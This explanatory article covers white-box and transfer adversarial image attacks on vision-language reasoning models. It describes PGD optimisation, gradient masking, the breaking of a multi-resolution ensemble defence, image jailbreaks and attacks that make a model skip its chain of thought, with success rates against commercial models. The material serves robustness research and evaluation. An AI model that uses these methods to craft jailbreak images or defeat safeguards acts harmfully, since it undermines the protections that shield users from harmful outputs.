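# Defences against white-box adversarial attacks on vision-language reasoning models

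## How a white-box image attack works

An adversarial attack on an image model is a small, deliberate change to a picture, usually invisible to people, that makes the model give a different output. Researchers first showed the effect systematically in 2013, in neural networks that sort photographs into categories. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, are also vulnerable. Many newer VLMs are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some researchers hope that these steps will help a model resist an altered image. Others retrain the part of the model that processes pixels, add noise to the image or clean it first, or instruct the model to ignore anything an attacker may have added. How well these defences work depends on what the attacker can do. The hardest to defend against is a white-box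 attacker, who has the model's weights and can calculate how changing each pixel affects the output.

### From pixels to an answer

In a typical VLM, a vision encoder turns the pixels into a list of vectors, and a projection converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the question and generates the reply. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of the robustness literature, takes its encoder from CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet to give matching images and captions similar vectors (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*). In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, CLIP divides a 336×336-pixel image into 576 squares, each 14 pixels on a side, and the language model receives one vector per square.

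The language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At position t, it assigns every candidate token yₜ a probability P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, p), where x is the image, p is the prompt and y₁…yₜ₋₁ is the text so far. Every operation between the pixels and those probabilities is differentiable, a property that developers need for training and attackers exploit.

The encoder holds a small share of the model's parameters, between 1.6% and 18% in the four open models attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026). It also tends to be left out of safety training. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers commonly freeze the encoder while they tune the projection and the language model, which leaves its existing weaknesses in place.

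A reasoning model has the same structure but is trained differently. For example, according to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the current open model *Qwen3-VL* pairs a newer encoder, SigLIP-2, with a language model that its developers fine-tuned on long chains of thought and then trained further by reinforcement learning, partly to make its reasoning more consistent. Such a model generates reasoning tokens first and conditions its answer on them, which takes more computation at inference time. In the standard design, the encoder runs only once, before the reasoning begins, so if an attack has corrupted the image vectors, the model reasons from those vectors and cannot process the pixels again. The reasoning may still help, for instance by catching a contradiction between what the image seems to show and what the question implies.

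### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

Ye and colleagues define the levels of access by what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the inputs, outputs, architecture, parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker has only the inputs and outputs. Grey-box access lies between the two, and for VLMs it often means the attacker knows the vision encoder but not the language model behind it. An adaptive attacker also knows which defence is in use and designs the attack around it.

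Black-box attackers, who cannot see inside the target model, can use a transfer attack. They optimise an image against other models that they can access, then show it to the target model. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests such attacks on closed models. Its strongest attack adjusts a source photograph until five public vision encoders assign it vectors close to those of an unrelated target photograph. The researchers then asked the closed models to caption the adjusted image, and counted a success when another language model judged the caption sufficiently similar to a caption of the target photograph. With changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, the attack succeeded on 36.8% of image pairs for GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, all with reasoning switched off or set low.

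Those are high rates for an attacker who has never seen the target's weights, but they depend on a large perturbation limit. A simpler version of the attack, with three encoders and a random starting point, succeeded on 61.6% of pairs against open models at 16/255 but only 22.5% at 8/255. White-box attacks do severe damage at 4/255. A defence that stops transferred images has therefore faced a much weaker attack than one optimised against the defended model itself. This difference matters a good deal for the reasoning results, because the best known of them rest on transferred images alone.

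Attackers also differ in what they want:

- In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do.
- In a targeted attack, the model must give an answer that the attacker chose in advance.
- In a jailbreak, the model must produce harmful content that its training would normally lead it to refuse.

Making a model answer wrongly is easier than making it give a particular answer. Zini and colleagues ran 50 optimisation steps through the encoder alone, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255). At least 93% of their untargeted attacks succeeded on each of the four models. Their targeted attacks, which tried to make the model describe a different, randomly chosen picture, succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time. They interpret the 2%, for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, as a sign of robustness, but 50 steps may just have been too few. Malik, Naseer and Khan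 (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran 10,000 steps through the whole of LLaVA and reached targeted success rates near 100% with smaller pixel changes.

The limit on how much an attacker may change the image is called the perturbation budget, written ε. If δ is the change to the image, the usual rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ means the largest change to any single value. Ordinary image files store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets a value of 120 move anywhere between 116 and 124. The attacker may change every value in the image at once. Other norms restrict the change differently. The L0 norm, for example, counts how many values change, regardless of how much. The budget is a convention that stands in for "a person would not notice" and makes experiments comparable, but a real attacker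 does not have to keep to it.

### The objective and the PGD update

The attacker needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and training already supplies one. Malik and colleagues write the loss for a correct answer y as

L(θ; x, p, y) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, p)

where θ stands for the model's weights. The loss is small when the model finds the correct answer likely and large when it finds it unlikely. A developer adjusts θ to lower it. An untargeted attacker leaves θ alone and looks for the δ that raises it most:

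maximise L(θ; x + δ, p, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen answer and minimises the loss instead. In a jailbreak, the attacker maximises the probability of the forbidden content. With a reasoning model, the attacker must also decide whether y contains only the final answer or the chain of thought as well.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

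δ ← Π(δ + α·sign(∇L))

- **δ** is the current perturbation, one number for each colour channel of each pixel. It starts at zero or at small random values.
- **∇L** is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. It has one entry per input value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. One pass forward through the model and one pass back yield all the entries together.
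- **sign** reduces each entry to +1 or −1 (or 0, where the entry is exactly zero). The attack keeps the direction and discards the size.
- **α** is the step size, usually well below ε.
- **Π** is the projection. It moves any entry of δ that has left the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest end of the range. Implementations also keep x + δ within valid pixel values.
- **←** means that the result replaces the old δ.

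Suppose ε = 4/255, α = 1/255, and a pixel value is 3/255 above its original. If its gradient entry is positive, the step takes it to 4/255 above the original. If the entry is positive again, the next step takes it to 5/255, and the projection returns it to 4/255. If the entry later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value starts to fall. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this update with ε = 4/255 and repeats it until the model answers incorrectly. In a targeted attack that minimises a loss, the plus sign before α becomes a minus.

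### Why many tiny changes add up

Changes of four brightness levels in 255 can affect even a model that copes well with blur, poor light and bad cameras. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued that this happens mainly because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has very many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. Earlier accounts had blamed the networks' non-linearity, or overfitting.

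Consider a model that computes a single score s = Σ wᵢxᵢ from a colour image of 224×224 pixels. It has 224×224×3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose that the weights wᵢ have a mean absolute value of 0.001. A perturbation δ moves the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ, and the attacker gets the most out of each term by setting δᵢ = +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. Every term then has the same sign, and the total is

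ε × Σ|wᵢ| = (4/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 2.4.

A typical pixel value contributes about 0.000016 to the total fall of 2.4 in the score. If the score is the log-odds of the correct answer, this fall divides the odds by roughly eleven, so a model that gave the correct answer a probability of 90% now gives it less than 50%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. Suppose every weight has magnitude exactly 0.001 and each δᵢ is +ε or −ε with equal probability, chosen independently. The terms then mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by ε × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.006. The attacker's perturbation is about 390 times as effective as this equally faint noise, so a model's tolerance of ordinary noise is a poor guide to its tolerance of an attack. The example also shows why large inputs make a model more vulnerable. If the mean weight magnitude stayed the same, doubling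 the width and height of the image would quadruple the shift an attacker could cause.

For this linear model, the best δ is ε·sign(w), and since w is the gradient of the score, an attacker can reach it in a single step. Goodfellow and his co-authors applied the same step to real networks. In their best-known example, a perturbation of 0.007 per pixel value, less than 2/255, changed the classification from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%. But a VLM is not linear over the whole budget. Its gradient describes the loss well only near the point where it was computed, so PGD takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

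### Images against text, and who holds the weights

An attacker could change the text of the prompt instead, but that search is harder because tokens are discrete. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the attacker can use the gradient to find which way to move each one, and can always make a small move in that direction. This makes the image easier to search even though it has far more options. With nine permitted levels for most of its 150,528 values, a 224×224 image at 4/255 has something like 10^143,000 permitted variants, whereas a five-token prefix from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^22.

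Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change text gradually. Chen and colleagues describe the usual workaround. The attacker computes gradients with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens and uses them to shortlist promising substitutions. Because the gradients are only a rough guide, the attacker then tests a sample of these substitutions on the model, and repeats the process from the start. Readers would also notice a strange prefix more easily than a shift of 4/255 in pixel values, which is imperceptible.

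Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading the weights and computing gradients through them. For closed models, this access is limited to the developer's staff and anyone who steals the weights. Products often fall between these cases because they reuse public components. Zini and colleagues note that an attacker can prepare images on a known open model and use them against any system that relies on the same architecture or encoder. The 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL share one encoder, which makes up only 0.9% of the larger model, so an attacker who targets the encoder doesn't need to load the rest.

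The attack can also be run with little compute. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds per image on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, when they computed gradients through the encoder only. Going through the full model took more than 20 minutes and produced no successful image. Other groups have attacked full models successfully, so that result probably reflects the particular set-up Zini and colleagues used. The encoder-only attack is fast enough for one person to run on a rented machine.

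### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is stricter. A question counts only if the model answers it correctly under every permitted perturbation:

robust accuracy = the average over questions of min 1[f(x + δ, p) = y], with the minimum over all δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f(x + δ, p) is the model's answer, and 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. If any permitted δ is harmful, the minimum is zero. When the set of alterations is short and fixed, an experimenter can try them all, as Chen and colleagues do with a pool of distracting sentences for text models. Images have too many possible alterations for this, so experimenters run the strongest attack they can and report the model's accuracy under it. The published figure is therefore an upper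 bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, with its ordinary CLIP encoder and no defence, on 500 images from each of four question-answering datasets. Its accuracy on clean images averaged 54.6%. After 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that tunes its own step size, the average fell to 14.0% with a budget of 4/255 and 12.5% with a budget of 8/255. They then ran APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, which uses several acceptable answers as labels and attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. Accuracy fell to zero on all four datasets. The model and budget were the same in both 8/255 tests, so the 12.5% reflected the limits of the first attack rather than any resistance in the model.

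Results from weaker attacks can be far more misleading than that. Fox and colleagues used PGD with few steps, starting from five at the smallest budget, and found that LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy fell only 6.8 points at 4/255, from 87.4% to 80.6%. For Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, accuracy was 32.4% at 4/255 but 37.4% at 128/255, which shows that something was wrong with the attack. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every perturbation permitted at 4/255 is also permitted at 128/255. The larger budget is even enough to turn any picture into uniform grey. Each test used a random sample of 500 questions, which may account for part of the gap but does not explain why the much larger budget did no more damage. PGD probably failed to find harmful images that existed, so Llama 3.2 Vision's accuracy at high budgets is poor evidence of robustness.

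The same worst-case idea yields a method of defence. Adversarial training replaces the usual training problem with a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ; x + δ, p, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximisation runs the attack described earlier against the current model. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the images the attack produced, and then the attack runs again on the new weights. Malik and colleagues use three PGD steps at 4/255 for the attack. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the model, so even this short attack roughly quadruples the computation per training example, and a stronger one would need more. The robustness a VLM gains depends heavily on which parts of the model are trained this way and when.

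Training is meant to reduce the loss on attacked images by making the model answer correctly throughout the permitted range. With so few steps, it can instead reduce the loss by distorting the gradients, so that three steps of PGD fail to find harmful images that remain close by. Fox and colleagues list this problem, called gradient masking, among the standard pitfalls of evaluation. The two outcomes look alike during training, and an experimenter who tests with the same short attack will record a high robust accuracy for both.

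## A defence that passed standard tests and then failed

A long and varied test can also miss gradient masking. The best-documented recent case comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to attack thoroughly. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that needed no adversarial training but scored about as well on the standard benchmark as the best adversarially trained classifiers. Within months, another group used only existing techniques to cut the defence's accuracy under attack to a fraction of that score.

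### How the defence works

Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned ResNet152, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 32×32-pixel photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. They changed both the network's input and the way it produces its answer.

On the input side, the defence makes four copies of the image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and scales the smaller ones back up to 32. It adds random noise before and after the upscaling, shifts each copy by up to three pixels, and slightly varies the contrast and colour. The network receives the copies as one stack of 12 channels instead of the usual three. The idea came from the small involuntary movements of the eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of one scene. A perturbation has to work at several resolutions at once, under noise the attacker cannot predict.

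On the output side, the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a classifier label a dog as a car, the features in the middle layers still mostly resemble a dog's. They therefore attached small classifiers to many of the layers and combined the scores with a rule they call CrossMax. With a plain average, an attacker could succeed by fooling a single layer very strongly. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts from each class's scores the highest that any layer gives it. The final score for each class is its median across layers or, in the released code, its third-highest score.

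Suppose three layers score an attacked picture of a dog. Layer A gives dog 5 and car 3, layer B gives dog 4 and car 3, and layer C, where the attack succeeded, gives dog 1 and car 20. The averages are 3.3 for dog and 8.7 for car, so averaging produces the wrong answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which turns the dog scores into 0, 0 and −19 and the car scores into −2, −1 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score, which changes nothing here because both are already 0. The medians are 0 for dog and −1 for car, so CrossMax correctly chooses dog.

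Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defended classifier with AutoAttack, a popular fixed benchmark suite. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four main parts: two versions of APGD with different loss functions, an attack that searches for a nearby decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. At a budget of 8/255, the classifier's accuracy was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Adding light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, which were 5 and 9 points above the best published results.

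Fort and Lakshminarayanan also optimised images directly against the model, and the results looked to people like the target class rather than noise. They conjectured that a model whose attacks are interpretable in this way will also be robust.

### What the re-evaluation found

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and measured 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack. The higher published figures came from larger models trained for longer, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released. The fair baseline for the results that follow is therefore 62% rather than the published 72%.

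The group suspected gradient masking, in which harmful images exist nearby but the gradients do not lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had described several ways a defence can cause this. It can use operations that have no derivative or a misleading one, make random choices that add noise to each computed gradient, or run such a long chain of computation that the gradients vanish or become extremely large. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, relied on masking, and they broke six of those completely and one partially.

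In the ensemble defence, both the randomness and CrossMax made the gradient less useful to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the space around an image and found many spikes, which mostly disappeared when they held the random choices fixed. The example above suggests how CrossMax adds to the problem. The dog score is exactly 0 and stays there under small pixel changes, while the car score depends only on layer B. The gradient therefore helps the attacker fool layer B but gives no information about layer A, although fooling either would be enough. With many layers, the layer that sets a class's score can change from one attack step to the next, which changes the gradient abruptly.

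An existing unit test confirmed the suspicion. The group replaced the classifier's final layer with one trained to guarantee that every image had a harmful neighbour, then ran the original attack code. The attack found one only 60% of the time.

They then built a stronger attack by removing the obstacles one at a time. To get round CrossMax, they swapped it for a plain average, optimised the image against that easier network, and showed the finished image to the real defence. To get round the randomness, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws:

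∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is the defence's random transformation, and t₁…tₙ are n independent draws of it. The attacker knows the distribution of t but cannot know the next draw, and so looks for an image that works on average.

The averaging matters because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 0.2, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw has the right sign about 58% of the time. The mean of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it has the right sign about 98% of the time.

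| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| … optimised with an average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| … with EOT added | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| … with more draws, tuned steps and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and a similar one built on APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

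These figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so sampling error on the last row is about three points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point fall on CIFAR-10. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reported 47% accuracy under attack for a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by ordinary adversarial training, at essentially the same perturbation budget. The ensemble defence's accuracy was less than a quarter of that, although the networks differ.

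At its highest settings, the attack takes 400 steps with 100 draws each, or 40,000 gradient computations per image. This is practical for a small classifier. Each computation takes far more compute on a VLM, so evaluators will be tempted to use fewer draws, which will make a randomised defence look better.

The first version of the re-evaluation mistakenly put the defence's accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced that result to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited each round's perturbation relative to the previous round's image instead of the original. The total perturbation therefore grew from 8/255 to about 16/255 in the second round and could reach 160/255 by the last. The re-evaluation team acknowledged the error, and the table gives the corrected results. In the corrected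 PGD attack, one script saves the attacked images to disk and a separate script evaluates them.

Fort maintains that the defence has limited but real robustness. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version, which uses all 54 layers, under a properly bounded attack. Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture, the audience saw two attacked pictures with a short list of classes and mostly chose the same wrong class as the model. If that were typical, a budget of 8/255 would sometimes change what such tiny pictures show. But two pictures are weak evidence, and many of the perturbations Zhang and colleagues show have no visible meaning.

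Zhang and colleagues concluded that the defence should not be added to the three approaches they regard as established: adversarial training, certification (which proves a minimum level of robustness), and randomised smoothing (which averages predictions on many noisy copies of an image). They also rejected the argument that interpretable gradients show a model is robust. Robust models often have such gradients, but this model had them too and was not robust. Whether the version with added adversarial training is robust remains unknown, because its weights were never public.

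### Six tests in order of strength

Robustness tests differ in how much the attacker knows about the target and uses against it. From weakest to strongest:

1. Random noise within the budget uses nothing about any model.
2. Fixed or transferred images exploit the weaknesses of other models. Attack-Bard, the image set in OpenAI's test of longer reasoning on adversarial images, belongs here.
3. Query attacks submit images to the target and use its outputs to improve them.
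4. A single gradient attack, such as PGD, uses the target's weights.
5. An ensemble of attacks, such as AutoAttack, tries several loss functions and search methods.
6. An adaptive attack also exploits how the particular defence works.

Passing one of these tests does not guarantee a defence any minimum score on the next. Even if a model answers correctly on every image a test tries, its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because the test may have missed permitted images that cause wrong answers. In the linear example from the first section, random noise barely changed the score, but an optimised perturbation of the same size could reverse the answer. The ensemble defence scored 62% under AutoAttack but 11% under an adaptive attack. LLaVA's scores also differed between APGD and APGD-Ensemble.

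The order describes what an attacker may use, and a particular run can break it. Plain PGD with 500 steps did more damage to the ensemble defence than AutoAttack did, probably because the extra steps averaged out some of the noise. Such reversals are informative. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons:

- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
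- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An unlimited budget does not bring success to 100%.
- Random sampling finds harmful images that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase success.

Several later studies show at least one of these signs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applies adversarial attacks to ballot-reading classifiers. One iterative attack left a network with 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255, which allows any change to the image. The researchers recognised the masking and changed the attack. Zini and colleagues read a 2% success rate as robustness in Phi-3.5-Vision, but the rate stayed about the same at every budget they tried, which is better evidence that the attack had stalled than that the model was robust.

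The absence of these signs proves little, though. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise a trend of treating the five signs as a sufficient test. They argue that the list misses some cases of gradient masking, particularly in defences that inject random noise.

Adaptive tests can also be weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. The original researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

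The strength of a test also depends on how the attack is run. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents SAFER, a method for protecting classifiers that keep adjusting themselves during use. Its developers ran AutoAttack on a surrogate model and then showed the resulting images to the protected model, so the protected model faced only a transfer attack. The paper explicitly limits its claim to black-box transfer and leaves the fully adaptive attacker as an unsolved problem.

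### Images that fail to transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) show in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that a failed transfer attack can reveal little. They studied more than 40 open VLMs. For each attack, they optimised one image to raise the probability of harmful replies across a set of harmful requests, then used Claude 3 Opus to rate how harmful and useful the replies were.

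An image optimised to jailbreak one model always worked on that model, usually within 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. It had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the original. Optimising an image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and the resulting image jailbroke all eight but no models outside the group.

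The attack transferred only between closely related models. When the target had the same starting weights and some additional training data, the harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. When the target was a later checkpoint of the attacked model, transfer weakened with further training and had nearly disappeared after three passes through the data instead of one. The attack did not transfer at all to a target trained in two stages instead of one. On the other targets, an image optimised against eight "highly similar" models scored close to the maximum.

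Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that VLMs may be more robust to transfer attacks than language models or image classifiers, though they explicitly do not claim that such attacks don't exist. Their result also shows that testing only with transferred images can be misleading, since nearly every model in the study would have passed a test made of the other models' images even though every model they attacked directly failed.

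Later attacks have transferred much better, at least when the aim is a wrong description. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, take the same basic approach as Shahgir and colleagues, using five open models to bring an image's vectors close to those of a target picture. They match both the vector for the whole image and clusters of vectors for its parts. At each step they average the gradient over copies of the image with altered brightness and colour balance, much as EOT does, so that the perturbation depends less on the quirks of one encoder.

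The tests of the new attack used 1,000 image pairs at 16/255 and again measured success by comparing captions. The attack averaged a 75.0% success rate on six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Among earlier attacks run with the same surrogates, budget and number of steps, the strongest averaged 58.9% and the two weakest 0.1% and 0.6%. In August 2026 the new attack averaged 66.7% on five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A developer who had tested any of the first six models with only the two weakest attacks would have found that model almost perfectly robust.

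These results do not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, because the attacks have different goals. To get a wrong caption, an attacker mainly has to move the image vectors, and encoders trained on similar data probably respond to similar changes. A jailbreak must also steer the language model through a long reply. Even so, jailbreaks now transfer to some extent. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average success rates of 17% to 35% on three older commercial models, at a perturbation budget of 32/255.

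### What a white-box claim must contain

Claiming that a defence withstands a white-box attack means claiming that no permitted image defeats it. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack method works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Without a mathematical proof, the claim is only as good as the search behind it, so readers need enough detail to judge that search. The cases above suggest which details to ask for.

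- The claim should state the norm, the budget, the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows. That knowledge should include the weights and the defence, together with the distribution of any random choices, though not the particular draws.
- The attack should target the whole defence. If a component blocks the gradient, the evaluator should also try a smoother substitute, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax.
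- For a randomised defence, the evaluator should use EOT and raise the number of draws and steps until accuracy stops falling. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain beyond 100 draws, though that number may not hold for other defences.
- The loss should track actual failure. Tramèr and colleagues found evaluations in which even a perfect optimiser could miss, because a high loss did not mean a wrong answer. A VLM could show the same problem if the attack makes "two" less likely and the model answers "2". With a reasoning model, an attack on the final answer and an attack on the chain of thought may also give different results.
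- Success should rise with the budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. Black-box attacks should not outperform white-box ones.
- Separate code should check the saved images against the original pictures, since an evaluator's bug can make a defence look worse than it is, or better.
- The report should give clean accuracy, the score of an undefended model under the same attack, and the number of images.
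- Other researchers should be able to obtain the code and weights. Without them nobody can repeat the search or improve on it.

A defence that meets all of these conditions may still fail against a better attack later. Researchers would then learn something new about the defence, whereas the failure of the multi-scale ensemble mostly showed that the test was weak.

### Whether closed models need white-box tests

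Developers of closed models can reasonably reply that outsiders do not hold their weights, so black-box tests measure the threat those models face. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of such attacks, of which 36 also assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest are in between or mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues' results partly support the developers' reply, because they show that a model can fail every white-box test and still be hard to jailbreak with images made using other models.

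The reply justifies strong black-box tests, but a fixed set of old images is not a strong test, because it includes only attacks that existed when it was made. In Jia and colleagues' tests on the same six commercial models, average success ranged from 0.1% to 75% depending on the attack, and none of the attacks used the models' weights. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports 26% targeted success on Claude 3.5, compared with 7% for an earlier attack. The reply also depends on the weights staying secret and on no close relative of the model becoming public, since images transferred well between highly similar models.

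A developer always has white-box access to its own model. Anyone with that access can also run every black-box attack, so a model that truly withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones. If the model fails, the developer learns how much its safety depends on keeping the weights secret. Google's Gemini researchers apply similar reasoning to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), they warn that non-adaptive tests miss what an attacker who knows the defence can do, and they designed their own attacks around each defence to avoid relying on its secrecy.

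OpenAI follows part of this approach with text. The robustness section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns, and it counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. The vision section covers a set of disallowed requests that combine text and images, first used with ChatGPT Agent. Neither section reports a gradient-based attack on images. OpenAI may run such attacks without publishing them, but these sections give no evidence about how GPT-6 Astra would handle an image optimised against its own weights.

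## Chain of thought under direct attack

A model that writes out its reasoning gives an attacker more to get right, because the altered image has to mislead it through several sentences about the picture before it answers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, gave the first evidence of how much this helps when the attacker has the weights. They attacked MiniGPT4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5, all old models by now, and none is a reasoning model in the current sense. MiniGPT4 and OpenFlamingo reasoned only because they were prompted to, for instance with a request for at least three sentences of reasoning before the answer. LLaVA had to be fine-tuned before it could do the same.

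The multiple-choice questions came from two datasets. A-OKVQA contains questions about photographs that require everyday knowledge, and ScienceQA contains questions drawn from school science lessons. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, using at most 200 PGD steps, but could not change the text.

### Three objectives

The model outputs some reasoning, then a sentence that gives the chosen letter. Let t be the output on the original image and t′ the output on the altered one. Wang and colleagues designed three attacks, each using PGD to maximise a different loss.

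The answer attack tries to change only the letter:

L = CE(g(t′), g(t))

The function g extracts the letter from the output. CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the original letter less probability.

The rationale attack tries to change the reasoning as well. If r and r′ are the reasoning parts of t and t′, its loss is

L = KL(r′, r) + CE(g(t′), g(t))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the model's token probabilities in the two pieces of reasoning.

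The stop-reasoning attack tries to make the model skip the reasoning and give a wrong letter straight away:

L = −CE(t′, t*) + CE(g(t′), g(t))

The template t* is a bare answer sentence, "The answer is", followed by an end-of-text marker. Because of the minus sign, the loss rises as the template becomes more likely.

Generating a full output at every step would have taken too long, so Wang and colleagues fed the model a text it had already written and computed all the token probabilities in one pass. They let the model write a new text only every tenth step. Between these updates, the gradient could be based on reasoning that the model would no longer produce for the current image.

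### The results

Wang and colleagues attacked only questions that the model had answered correctly with chain of thought. Accuracy with chain of thought therefore starts at 100%, and accuracy under attack is the share of those answers that stayed correct. This share is higher than robust accuracy over the whole dataset would be. If a model answered 60% of a dataset correctly and 36% of those answers stayed correct under attack, its robust accuracy would be about 22%.

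| Model and dataset | No chain of thought, original image (%) | No chain of thought, answer attack (%) | Chain of thought, answer attack (%) | Chain of thought, rationale attack (%) | Chain of thought, stop-reasoning attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 92.21 | 0.74 | 36.22 | 21.88 | 12.02 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 83.17 | 1.13 | 56.96 | 49.27 | 22.39 |
| MiniGPT4-7B, A-OKVQA | 61.38 | 0.76 | 16.06 | 29.06 | 2.87 |
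| MiniGPT4-7B, ScienceQA | 66.28 | 1.17 | 31.51 | 44.40 | 11.20 |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 34.80 | 3.52 | 11.14 | 10.79 | 4.95 |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 34.55 | 3.66 | 34.73 | 28.87 | 20.04 |

LLaVA shows the pattern most clearly. Under the answer attack, it gave almost no correct answers on either dataset without chain of thought. When it used chain of thought, more than a third of its answers on A-OKVQA and more than half on ScienceQA stayed correct under the same attack. The stop-reasoning attack then removed most of that advantage.

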